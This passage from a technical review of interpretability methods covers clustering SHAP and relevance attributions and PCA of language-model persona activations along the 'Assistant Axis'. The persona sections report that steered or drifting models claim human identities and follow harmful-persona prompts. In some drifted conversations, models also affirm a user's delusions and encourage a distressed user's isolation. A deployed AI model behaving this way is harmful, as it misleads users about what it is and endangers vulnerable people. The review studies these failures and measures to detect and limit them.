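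A colour cast poses a different problem because it covers the whole image, including the cells the classifier should examine. A pixel heatmap shows which areas were relevant, but it cannot easily show whether the classifier relied on the colour or the tissue structure there. Delzer and Bender therefore also clustered relevance from deeper layers, where separate groups of neurons may respond to colour and to structure. This helped in some cases, but they had no reliable way to know in advance which layer would work best.

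The watermark in CelebA Smiling was not an easy case for clustering, even though it was always in the same corner. Unlike the source tag in the horse pictures, it was present in every image and varied only in opacity. The researchers divided this continuous range at its midpoint, but the classifier processes images just above and just below that point in almost the same way. The heatmaps therefore form a continuous band, with no gap where a cluster could end.

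The classifiers also relied less on gender than on the simpler cues. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% on symmetric CelebA Blond, compared with 7.3% on symmetric CelebA Smiling and 1.8% on symmetric Squares. Some of the failure may therefore be due to this weaker reliance, which would leave weaker traces in the heatmaps under any method.

In two of the failed cases the heatmaps formed clusters, but around features other than the planted cue. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric variant these images all happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images with the bar and missed the colour cast. On CelebA Blond the clusters often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as failures because the goal was to recover the planted cue. But the bar and the background may well have influenced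 the classifiers. If so, SpRAy found a real problem that nobody had planted. Testing this would require removing the bar or replacing the background to see whether the predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

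## Clustering feature attributions on tabular data

Tabular data, such as records of loan applicants or patients, avoids SpRAy's difficulty with cues that change position because each column means the same thing in every row. An analyst can therefore compare attributions feature by feature. Most recent work that clusters attributions on tabular data uses SHAP values.

### SHAP values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the outcome of a game among its players according to what each contributed. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 by treating features as the players and the prediction as the outcome.

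Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 10% for the average loan applicant. For one applicant, it predicts 14% if it receives only the income, 11% if it receives only the postcode, and 19% if it receives both. If income is added first, it raises the prediction by 4 points and the postcode then raises it by 5. If the postcode is added first, it raises the prediction by 1 point and income then raises it by 8. SHAP averages over the two orders, attributing 6 points to income and 3 to the postcode. These add up to the 9-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average applicant's.

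With p features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed at this case's values and the others vary.

The analyst has to decide how the features outside S vary. They can be drawn from the whole dataset, or only from cases that match this one on the features in S. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that with correlated features the two options can give different attributions, even for a linear model. The examples below use independent features, for which the options agree.

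### From attributions to clusters

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) describes a five-step procedure. The analyst trains a model, computes a row of SHAP values for every case, plots the rows in two dimensions, clusters them, and describes each cluster by its average attributions and original feature values. Lin and Fukuyama used XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees, and HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and can label stray points as noise.

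Unlike clusters of raw data, clusters of SHAP values depend on the model. A feature that the model ignores has a SHAP value of zero for every case, so it adds nothing to the distances between cases. SHAP values also express the contributions of blood pressure and age in the same unit, that of the model's output. Two patients with the same predicted risk can therefore fall into different clusters if different features raised it.

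Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, compared clustering SHAP values with clustering raw features on 3,000 artificial patients with 30 random features. The sick patients belonged to three hidden subtypes, each defined by its own features, and the classifier was trained only to predict who was sick. Clustering the SHAP values recovered the subtypes almost perfectly, while clustering the raw features failed. The test favours SHAP because the features were independent noise, so the only groups came from the rule that determined who was sick. On real sensor data from aircraft maintenance, *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) found that using SHAP values instead of raw data improved measures of cluster quality by at most 0.03.

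Lin and Fukuyama applied their procedure to 2,422 people from a long-running Alzheimer's study, with 39 features each. The model classified them as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's with 93% accuracy, and the SHAP values formed seven clusters. Two of the three Alzheimer's clusters had almost identical average predictions. In one, the prediction came mostly from the Clinical Dementia Rating, a score based on interviews with the patient and a carer. Its average SHAP value was 1.91, against 0.22 for the MMSE, a short cognitive test. In the other, the MMSE contributed 1.21 and the Clinical Dementia Rating 0.57.

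Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might need different treatment. The clusters alone are weak evidence for that because they show which test scores the model used, not what caused the disease.

### The same data under three kinds of model

The type of model partly determines whether SHAP values form clusters. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) compared a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on three datasets.

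| Dataset | Decision tree | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 1,500 cases | four large clusters and many tiny ones | four clusters | four clusters |
| Handwritten digits, 25,000 images | many small clusters | clusters by digit | four digits separate, the other six merge |
| Alzheimer's | many small clusters | several subgroups within each diagnosis | normal patients separate, the rest form a continuum |

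The decision tree's clusters followed its leaves, the end points of its yes-or-no questions. All cases in a leaf get the same prediction, so a decision tree is likely to produce small, sharp clusters whatever the data look like. XGBoost is also built from trees, which encourages clustering, but less strongly.

On the Alzheimer's data the three models had similar accuracy (91% to 93%), but only the tree-based ones produced distinct subgroups. An analyst who had used only XGBoost could easily have mistaken a gradual progression for separate types of patient. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the neural network could use only the 737 patients with complete records. The UMAP plots may also exaggerate the subgroups, because UMAP can split one group into several, as it did in Delzer and Bender's tests.

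A more accurate model can have less orderly attributions. On the digit data, the neural network was the most accurate model, at 98%, but its SHAP values separated the digits less well than XGBoost's. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur, so SHAP credits different pixels for the same stroke in different images. The same position problem arises whenever the columns of a table lack a fixed meaning.

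### Clustering importance scores: R-LOCO

SHAP can credit a feature that has no effect on the case in question. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0,

where all features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For a case with x₆ = −0.5, changing x₃ does nothing. But in half of all orders x₃ comes before x₆, and at that point there is still an even chance that x₃ will matter. Its SHAP value is therefore x₃/4 instead of zero.

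Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), trains one predictor on all features and others that each leave out one feature. For regression, a feature's importance for a case is the increase in squared error when that feature is left out. R-LOCO then clusters cases by their importance scores, averages the scores within each cluster, and uses the averages to explain every case in the cluster. It assigns a new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

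Tests of the method used three artificial functions whose relevant features are known for every case. The table gives the share of relevant features that each method ranked at the top, over 50 runs. LIME, one of the other methods tested, fits a simple linear model to the outputs around a case and uses its weights as the attribution.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
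|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Clustering the importance scores worked better than clustering the inputs, though there was almost no difference for the function with interactions. R-LOCO was almost perfect when given the true regions, so most of its errors came from the clustering.

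The SHAP result for the linear pieces looks too low. For that function, exact SHAP values are three quarters of the feature's value for relevant features and one quarter for irrelevant ones. Ranking features by the size of these values should find the relevant ones about 80% of the time. R-LOCO would still be ahead, but by less than the table shows.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on real medical data about diabetes by setting the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. They worsened most with the features ranked highest by R-LOCO. Averaging SHAP values within clusters worked no better than using each case's own SHAP values.

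R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs. The outputs can be a model's predictions or the true outcomes. If they are the true outcomes, the clusters describe the data rather than any particular model.

### What a single average hides

Regional summaries help when a feature has opposite effects in different groups. Take f(x) = x₁x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 equally often and x₁ is independent of it and symmetric about zero. The slope of the best linear summary of f in terms of x₁ is

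Cov(x₁, f) / Var(x₁) = E[x₁²x₂] / E[x₁²] = E[x₂] = 0.

An analyst who reads only this summary would conclude that x₁ is irrelevant, although the output changes by one unit whenever x₁ does. Splitting the data by x₂ gives two linear summaries, f = x₁ in one half and f = −x₁ in the other, which together describe the model exactly.

GRANITE searches for such splits automatically by building a small decision tree on the original features. It chooses the splits that make different explanations of the same prediction agree as closely as possible. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to models of hourly bike rentals. The most useful split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

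Disagreement was measured as how far each feature's effect on individual predictions differed from its average effect. For a gradient-boosted model, a single split into two regions reduced this disagreement to 30% of its original level. Allowing up to four regions reduced it to 12%, and allowing up to eight reduced it to 4%. Each region also has a readable rule, such as "working day, after 7 a.m.", which clusters of attributions often lack.

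The gain is smaller when an effect changes gradually. If x₂ in the product function is uniform between −1 and 1, splitting at zero gives slopes of +½ and −½ but leaves a quarter of the variance of f unexplained. Four equal regions leave a sixteenth. Reducing this further requires more regions, and a long list of regions is hard to read.

### Why clustering SHAP values misses the two regimes

Clustering the SHAP values of the original product function, with x₂ = ±1, doesn't find the split. Before the analyst reveals any feature, the average output is zero. Revealing only x₁ leaves it at zero, because x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Revealing only x₂ also leaves it at zero, because x₁ averages zero. The whole output appears when the second feature arrives, so each feature gets all of the credit in one order and none in the other:

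φ₁ = φ₂ = x₁x₂ / 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP values | Slope of f in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | (1, 1) | +1 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| −2 | +1 | −2 | (−1, −1) | +1 |

K-means with two clusters groups the first two cases together and the last two together. This separates high outputs from low ones, but each cluster contains both regimes in equal numbers. Within the high-output cluster f equals |x₁|, so a linear summary there again gives x₁ a slope of zero. No other clustering algorithm can separate the regimes using these rows, because cases from different regimes have identical SHAP values. The same merging helped in the XOR example because the label to recover was the output.

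Clustering the slopes in the last column would separate the regimes, and so would adding x₂ to each row. Both remedies are easy here because the function is known, but with a real model the analyst would first have to suspect that the attributions were missing something.

The simulated data in the model comparison also contain a product of two features. There, the SHAP clusters did separate the two sign combinations that lead to one class (first feature positive and second negative, or the reverse). This was possible because the scores also included each feature on its own, as in 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂. With the product alone, the cases (3, −2) and (−3, 2) would have the same SHAP values for these two features, and the two combinations would merge into one cluster.

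R-LOCO has the same weakness. Amoukou and Brunel discuss the product function, using other variable names, and note that both importance scores equal x₁² in either regime. They propose adding the signed change in the prediction to each row. That change equals f for both features, so (2, +1) and (−2, −1) still have identical rows, and this addition does not separate the regimes when x₁ is symmetric about zero.

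### Number of clusters, distance and scaling

An older study of Italian small businesses shows how much these choices can matter. In *SHAP and LIME*, Gramegna and Giudici (2021) trained XGBoost to predict company defaults, using about 139,000 records with 46 features, then clustered the SHAP values and the LIME weights of the test cases. They tried two to nine clusters and judged the results by silhouette score, which compares each case's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and scores near 0 mean the clusters overlap.

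Two clusters gave the best silhouette score for both methods, 0.370 for SHAP and 0.143 for LIME. A second classifier given only the attributions also predicted defaults slightly better from SHAP values (AUC 0.864, against 0.839 for LIME, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gramegna and Giudici conclude that SHAP discriminates better between companies. But the two clusters may be risky and safe companies, which the model's output already distinguishes. In the product function, SHAP values also separate high outputs from low ones without showing how the model works, so a good silhouette score is not evidence of fidelity.

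Gramegna and Giudici rescaled each column by its spread, as is usual for raw data in mixed units. SHAP values already share a unit, and the spread of a feature's values shows how strongly it affects the predictions. Rescaling them gives more weight to features that hardly affect the predictions, which partly undoes the advantage of clustering attributions.

Researchers sometimes report a different number of clusters from the one that scores best. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026), k-means on the SHAP values of 20,000 census tracts scored 0.40 with two clusters and 0.35 with three. The researchers chose three because two only separated rural areas from the rest, and they call the choice pragmatic. HDBSCAN does not need a preset number of clusters, but its settings still affect the result. In Lin and Fukuyama's first simulation, a finer setting split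 one of the four clusters according to a feature with little influence.

The number of clusters mattered less for R-LOCO. On the function with linear pieces, it found between 96% and 98% of the relevant features whether k-means used 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. Splitting a region into several clusters does little harm if the analyst only wants averages, but reporting 20 clusters as 20 types of case would be misleading.

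### Stability when the model or the sample changes

Retraining a model on the same data can change its SHAP values. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. Correlated features can stand in for each other, and which one a model uses depends on chance. Switching to another type of model can have an even larger effect. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the five most important features of two model types had an average overlap of 0.44 (shared features divided by all features on either list).

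Clusters can remain stable despite some of this variation. Zheng and colleagues clustered 3,118 hospital patients aged 65 or over by the SHAP values of a model that predicts delirium after surgery. They repeated the analysis with nine more models, trained with different seeds and data splits. After they matched the four clusters across models, the median agreement with the original assignment was above 88%.

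A smaller study had less stable results. In *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) grouped 171 women with migraine by what drove a model's predictions of small lesions in the brain's white matter. They resampled the women 1,000 times, clustered each sample, and measured how well the three original clusters reappeared. The average overlaps for the three clusters were 0.77, 0.64 and 0.58, where 1 means identical membership. The silhouette score was 0.271.

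The SHAP clusters also had almost nothing in common with clusters based on the women's age and migraine severity (an adjusted Rand index of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical). This doesn't show which grouping is more useful. The model explained only 22% of the variance in lesion volume, and 10% when the researchers repeated every step of feature selection within the cross-validation. Clusters of its SHAP values can't be much more informative about the disease than its predictions are.

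Lin and Fukuyama analysed the same 2,422 people in the Alzheimer's data twice, so the results can be compared directly. XGBoost's accuracy was 93% both times, but the second analysis found eight clusters instead of seven, and the Alzheimer's patients fell into two clusters instead of three. The contrast between the interview score and the MMSE reappeared but was weaker. The interview score contributed 0.97 in one cluster and 0.58 in the other, and the MMSE contributed 0.31 and 0.84 respectively.

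One way to guard against such changes is to fix the clusters on one set of cases and test them on another. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* did this for hospital patients at risk of falling. The researchers computed the cluster centres from 3,016 patients whose falls the model had correctly predicted, assigned high-risk patients from a separate test set to those centres, and counted how many in each group fell.

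## PCA of a language model's personas: the Assistant Axis

PCA places cases along continuous directions rather than sorting them into groups as clustering does, so it suits properties that a model can have to varying degrees. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to study the characters, or personas, that a chatbot can adopt. A language model learns to write in many voices by learning to predict text of all kinds. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. The researchers looked for the main ways in which a model's activations differ between characters, then altered the activations to see whether the leading direction affected behaviour.

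### From roles to role vectors

The researchers studied three models with open weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, from *editor* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *hive*, and five instructions for playing each one. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five instructions, which gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. It also gave another 1,200 responses to the questions as its ordinary self.

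A second language model sorted the responses into three kinds. In some, the original model played the role fully and never mentioned being an AI. In others, it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded the rest, in which it refused or ignored the role. For every role with at least ten responses of one kind, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of those responses. A role such as robot could therefore produce two vectors, one for full role-play and one for partial role-play.

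This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Each vector is one row of the input table for PCA, and each of the table's several thousand columns corresponds to one activation.

### Two figures for variance explained

Four principal components explain 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, compared with eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small fractions of the several hundred components available, and Lu and colleagues describe the "persona space" as fairly low-dimensional.

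However, the rows are averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses. Suppose the variance between roles is 1 and the variance within each role, due to topic and wording, is 9. The role then accounts for 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the variance in single responses. In averages of 1,200 independent responses, the variance within roles falls to 9/1,200, and the role accounts for more than 99% of the total.

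Lu and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variance in the models' activations the persona components explain in ordinary use. Across 18,777 responses to questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

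The first figure shows that the differences between roles follow a few directions, but an analyst who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that these directions describe most of what happens inside the model. The paper does not state whether the second figure counts all the components or only the leading ones. If it counts all of them, it is less impressive, because several hundred directions chosen at random in layers of 4,608 to 8,192 activations would cover about 5 to 10% of the variance on average. Both figures measure variance, which does not show how strongly a component affects the output.

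### Naming a component from its extremes

PCA doesn't label the directions it finds. To interpret a direction, Lu and colleagues computed its cosine similarity with every role vector and looked at the roles with the highest and lowest values. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

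| Component | Model | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end | Proposed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama | ghost, hermit, wraith | evaluator, reviewer, consultant | role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | Llama | egregore, swarm, hive | teenager, amateur, fool | collective to individual |
| Second | Gemma | chef, bartender, playwright | synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | informal to systematic |
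| Third | Llama | idealist, survivor, blogger | robot, mathematician, virus | passionate to robotic? |
| Third | Qwen | caregiver, counselor, empath | hacker, spy, saboteur | empathetic to blunt? |
| Third | Gemma | archaeologist, collector, composer | teacher, tutor, instructor | solitary to relational? |

The question marks are the researchers' own. Their names for Gemma's components are less certain than they appear in the table. An appendix gives the same lists for Gemma's base version (the model before post-training) and different lists for the post-trained one, so one of the two tables must be mislabelled. If the appendix is right, the third component of the post-trained model has *philosopher*, *simulacrum* and *virus* at one end and *mechanic*, *tutor* and *procrastinator* at the other, and few readers would describe that contrast as "solitary to relational".

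Comparing the models gives a less subjective check. Their activations belong to different spaces, so there is no direct way to measure the angle between a component in Gemma and one in Llama. Lu and colleagues instead computed the cosine between each role and a component in one model, did the same for another model, and correlated the two sets of values.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
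|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

The agreement on the first component is striking because the models come from three companies. Part of the disagreement on later components may come from PCA itself. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can swap them or rotate them within the plane they span. Two models could therefore vary in the same plane but have different second and third components. Comparing the planes would test this better than comparing components one at a time.

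The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of roles. The first component ran from traits such as *calm* and *methodical* to traits such as *flippant* and *impulsive*. Correlations between models were all at least 0.70 on each of the first three components.

The strongest evidence for the name "Assistant-like" comes from the model's responses in its default persona. Lu and colleagues projected the average activation of these responses onto the first ten components. If the full range of the roles on each component is scaled to 1, the average was 0.03 from one extreme on the first component. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer extreme.

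### The choice of roles determines the first component

The first component is the direction in which a particular sample varies most, so a different set of roles can produce a different first component. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same 240 questions with 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent, through organisations, to nations and bodies such as the World Bank. They averaged the activations for each role and ran PCA on the averages, first for Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters and then for two larger models.

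The first component now ran from small to large social scale. Its cosine with the difference between the average large-scale and small-scale roles was 0.96 to 0.98 in all four models, and it explained 31% to 53% of the variance. In the two smaller models, the cosine between the social-scale direction and the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 and 0.35. The roles in the set with parents and central bankers vary most in social scale, whereas those in the set with ghosts and consultants vary most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

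The claim that personas vary mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant therefore holds for the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues chose. Their selection of responses may also have contributed to this result. Because they kept the partly played roles, some rows come from text in which the model calls itself an AI and others from text in which it never does.

Another difficulty is that activations reflect the words as well as the persona, and a bard and an analyst write differently. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on text that the post-trained version had written. The first three components of its activations had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. They conclude that these directions probably exist before post-training. This is plausible, but both models processed the same text, which may explain some of the agreement. A network with random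 weights would be a useful comparison, as Heap and colleagues recommend for sparse autoencoders.

To test the influence of wording, Qin and colleagues assigned the model each role, then fed it the same continuation regardless of the role. The order of the roles along the axis still closely matched the five levels, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Qwen and 0.96 for Llama. So at least in this case, the activations contain information about the role beyond the words of the answer.

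### Steering as a causal check

An analyst can test whether a component affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + α**v**.

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, **v** is the direction and α sets the strength. If **v** runs from other personas to the Assistant, a positive α should make the model more Assistant-like and a negative α less so. This doesn't follow from PCA alone, so the experiment could show that the interpretation is wrong.

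For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues steered along what they call the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the ordinary Assistant responses minus the average of the fully played role vectors. This direction differs slightly from the first component. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

The role-taking test used 50 roles that lie close to the Assistant, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*. An unsteered model usually accepts such a role but still describes itself as an AI. Four instructions per role and five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", gave 1,000 combinations for each steering strength. A judge model classified each answer as coming from an AI assistant or from a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

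Steering away from the Assistant made all three models give up their AI identity more often. Llama did so most readily, adopting human and nonhuman characters equally often. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, while Qwen tended to invent a human life. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked about its origins, the unsteered model answered that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with adversarial prompts that assign a harmful persona.

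The researchers repeated the role-taking test, steering along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis. The effects were similar, except that Qwen invented human experiences more often and spoke mystically less often. This second test is the direct evidence that PCA had found a direction the model uses.

Researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the Assistant Axis as the models completed phrases such as "My job is to", generating 400 completions for each phrase and steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious purposes. The base models had not been trained to act as an AI assistant, so this result suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from human characters already present in them.

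Strong steering can push the activations out of distribution, and strange output may then reflect that disruption more than the meaning of the steering direction. Qin and colleagues measured this on their axis of social scale. A judge rated the social scale of each answer from 1 to 5, on 12 questions that allowed a personal answer and 40 general questions about social policy.

| Model and questions | Pushed to small scale | Unsteered | Pushed to large scale |
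|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, personal | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Llama, general | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Qwen, personal | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Qwen, general | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |

The largest change was Llama's fall from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of the answers behind the lower figure had degenerated. The 23 intact answers averaged 3.00, so broken text alone does not explain the fall. Qwen had almost no room to move upwards on the general questions. Qin and colleagues also steered along random directions and along the Assistant Axis, and neither produced shifts as large. These controls matter because any large enough push changes a model's output somehow.

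Lu and colleagues steered only along the first component and a closely related direction. They acknowledge that they named the other components by reading lists of roles, and that testing those names would require the same steering experiments.

### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to measure how models' personas change during conversations. They had other language models play human users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each area. After each turn, they projected the model's activations onto the axis. All three models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations, and writing caused little movement apart from some in Gemma. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models moved away from the Assistant end, which the researchers call persona drift.

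Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the models in its summary as steadily drifting away. Another result in the paper points to a simpler cause than a gradual weakening of the model's character, since its position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict where on the axis the next response would land. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. A steady decline can therefore arise because the user's messages become steadily more emotional or insistent.

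To test whether the position affects what the model writes, Lu and colleagues replayed some conversations with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − **v** · min(⟨h, **v**⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, **v**⟩ is the position on the axis, with **v** scaled to length one. If the position is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and the formula leaves h unchanged. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. In Qwen, the researchers applied this at eight of the 64 layers.

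In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Uncapped Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Given the same user messages, capped Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In two other conversations, a distressed user withdrew from other people. The uncapped models encouraged this, while the capped ones recommended contact with others. These examples show that changing a model's position on the axis can change its response, but a few selected conversations cannot show how often this would help.

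### One direction for a complicated difference

A position on one axis also reduces different changes to a single number. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of the small model Gemma-3-4B into features. They compared the model's ordinary answers as the Assistant with its answers under four assigned personas and with stories it wrote. At the three layers examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

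A persona in this model therefore seems to keep part of the Assistant and add to it. One addition is a state that Danilov and colleagues call immersive simulation, which they suggest corresponds to drift along the Assistant Axis. Strengthening certain features at an early layer brought the Assistant back even after a persona had begun to speak. An auditor cannot tell from a low position on the axis whether a model has lost Assistant features or added others.

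The axis also relies on the assumption that personas differ along straight lines, which Lu and colleagues call "likely flawed". Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this assumption in *PersonaManifold* with about 2,000 personas on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 triplets, they asked which of two personas behaves more like a third. Straight-line distance between the activations gave the right answer 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Distance along a path through neighbouring personas, which can follow a curve, was right 66% to 68% of the time.

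Only part of the improvement comes from curvature, since a straight-line distance that accounts for how much the personas vary in each direction already reached 63% to 64%. Straight lines are therefore a usable but imperfect approximation in these models.

### Why a difference of means travels better

Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone applying the method to another model use the difference of means rather than the first component. They had trouble with the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the one in their main experiments. In that model, the component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others, and the model's ordinary responses did not lie at one end of it. Steering the model's base version along the component gave ambiguous results.

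A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the role vectors have mean (0, 0), with variance 9 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the ordinary Assistant responses average (0, 5). The first component is horizontal, and the Assistant's projection onto it is zero, the same as the average role's. The difference of means is (0, 5) − (0, 0) = (0, 5), which points toward the Assistant. PCA of the roles doesn't use the Assistant's position, so its first component can point toward the Assistant only by luck or because of which roles were chosen.

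The abstract of the version of *The Assistant Axis* at the machine-learning conference ICML describes the axis only as a direction in the activations, no longer as the leading component of persona space.

The difference of means has the opposite limitation, because it always returns a direction, even when the contrast is unimportant. That direction includes every average difference between the two sets of responses. The analyst must also know which contrast to look for. In this research, the contrast came from PCA and was then measured with the difference of means.

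### The axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined whether one axis works for all languages. They translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions into 30 languages and computed a separate Assistant Axis for each language in Qwen 3 32B. They computed each axis as a difference of means rather than with PCA, so it remains unknown whether the first principal component of Swahili role vectors, for example, would separate the Assistant from other characters.

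The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili (an angle of about 68 degrees) to 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees), with a mean of 0.743. Noise cannot explain a value as low as Swahili's. Two independent runs in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. If both languages shared one true axis, noise of this size would lower the cosine between them only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

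Languages that are more common on the web tended to have axes more similar to the English one. Cosine similarity averaged 0.846 for the most common group of languages, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for the rarest. Its correlation with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was 0.77, compared with 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese is common on the web, but in Qwen its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.621 with the English one.

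Some of the pattern may come from the measurements. Models split text in rare languages into more and shorter pieces, which partly accounted for the lower similarity, though a language's share of the web still mattered after Yoo and colleagues controlled for this splitting. The judge accepted 38% of responses as fully in role in the rarest group of languages and 82% in the most common group, but the researchers found the same correlation when they recomputed the axes without the judge's filter. No native speakers checked the translations, so some differences between the axes could still reflect differences between the prompts.

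An activation cap set for English would alter the model's normal behaviour in all 30 other languages, because ordinary responses in those languages lay below the English threshold on the English axis. The effect would be strongest in the rarest languages.

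## Why PCA shows simple features and hides complex ones

Lu and colleagues could test whether the components they found affected a chatbot's behaviour, but not what PCA had missed, because nobody has a full list of the features a chatbot computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks they designed, so they knew which features each network had to compute and could look for them in its activations.

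### Two features, equally well learned

In the first experiment, a network reads a list of zeros and ones and gives two yes/no answers about it. The easy answer simply repeats the value of an input. The hard answer says whether four other inputs contain an odd number of ones:

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

Changing any one of the four inputs flips the hard answer, so no input helps predict it on its own and no weighted sum with a threshold can compute it. The remaining inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them.

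The last of the network's four hidden layers has 64 units. For each answer, the output layer takes a weighted sum of their activations and compares it with a threshold, so the two features play the same role at this stage. After training, the network gave both answers correctly on every held-out test input.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, measured how strongly the last hidden layer represents a feature by using linear regression to predict the layer's 64 activations from the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one explained about 5%.

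The network uses both representations. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the typical activations without it from the typical activations with it, much as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. Pushing the activations along the resulting direction flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input. It changed the answer for the other feature only when the push was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push. This fits the variance figures, because when a yes/no feature has a tenth of the variance, its two groups of activations are about a third as far apart (1/√10).

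### What an analyst would see

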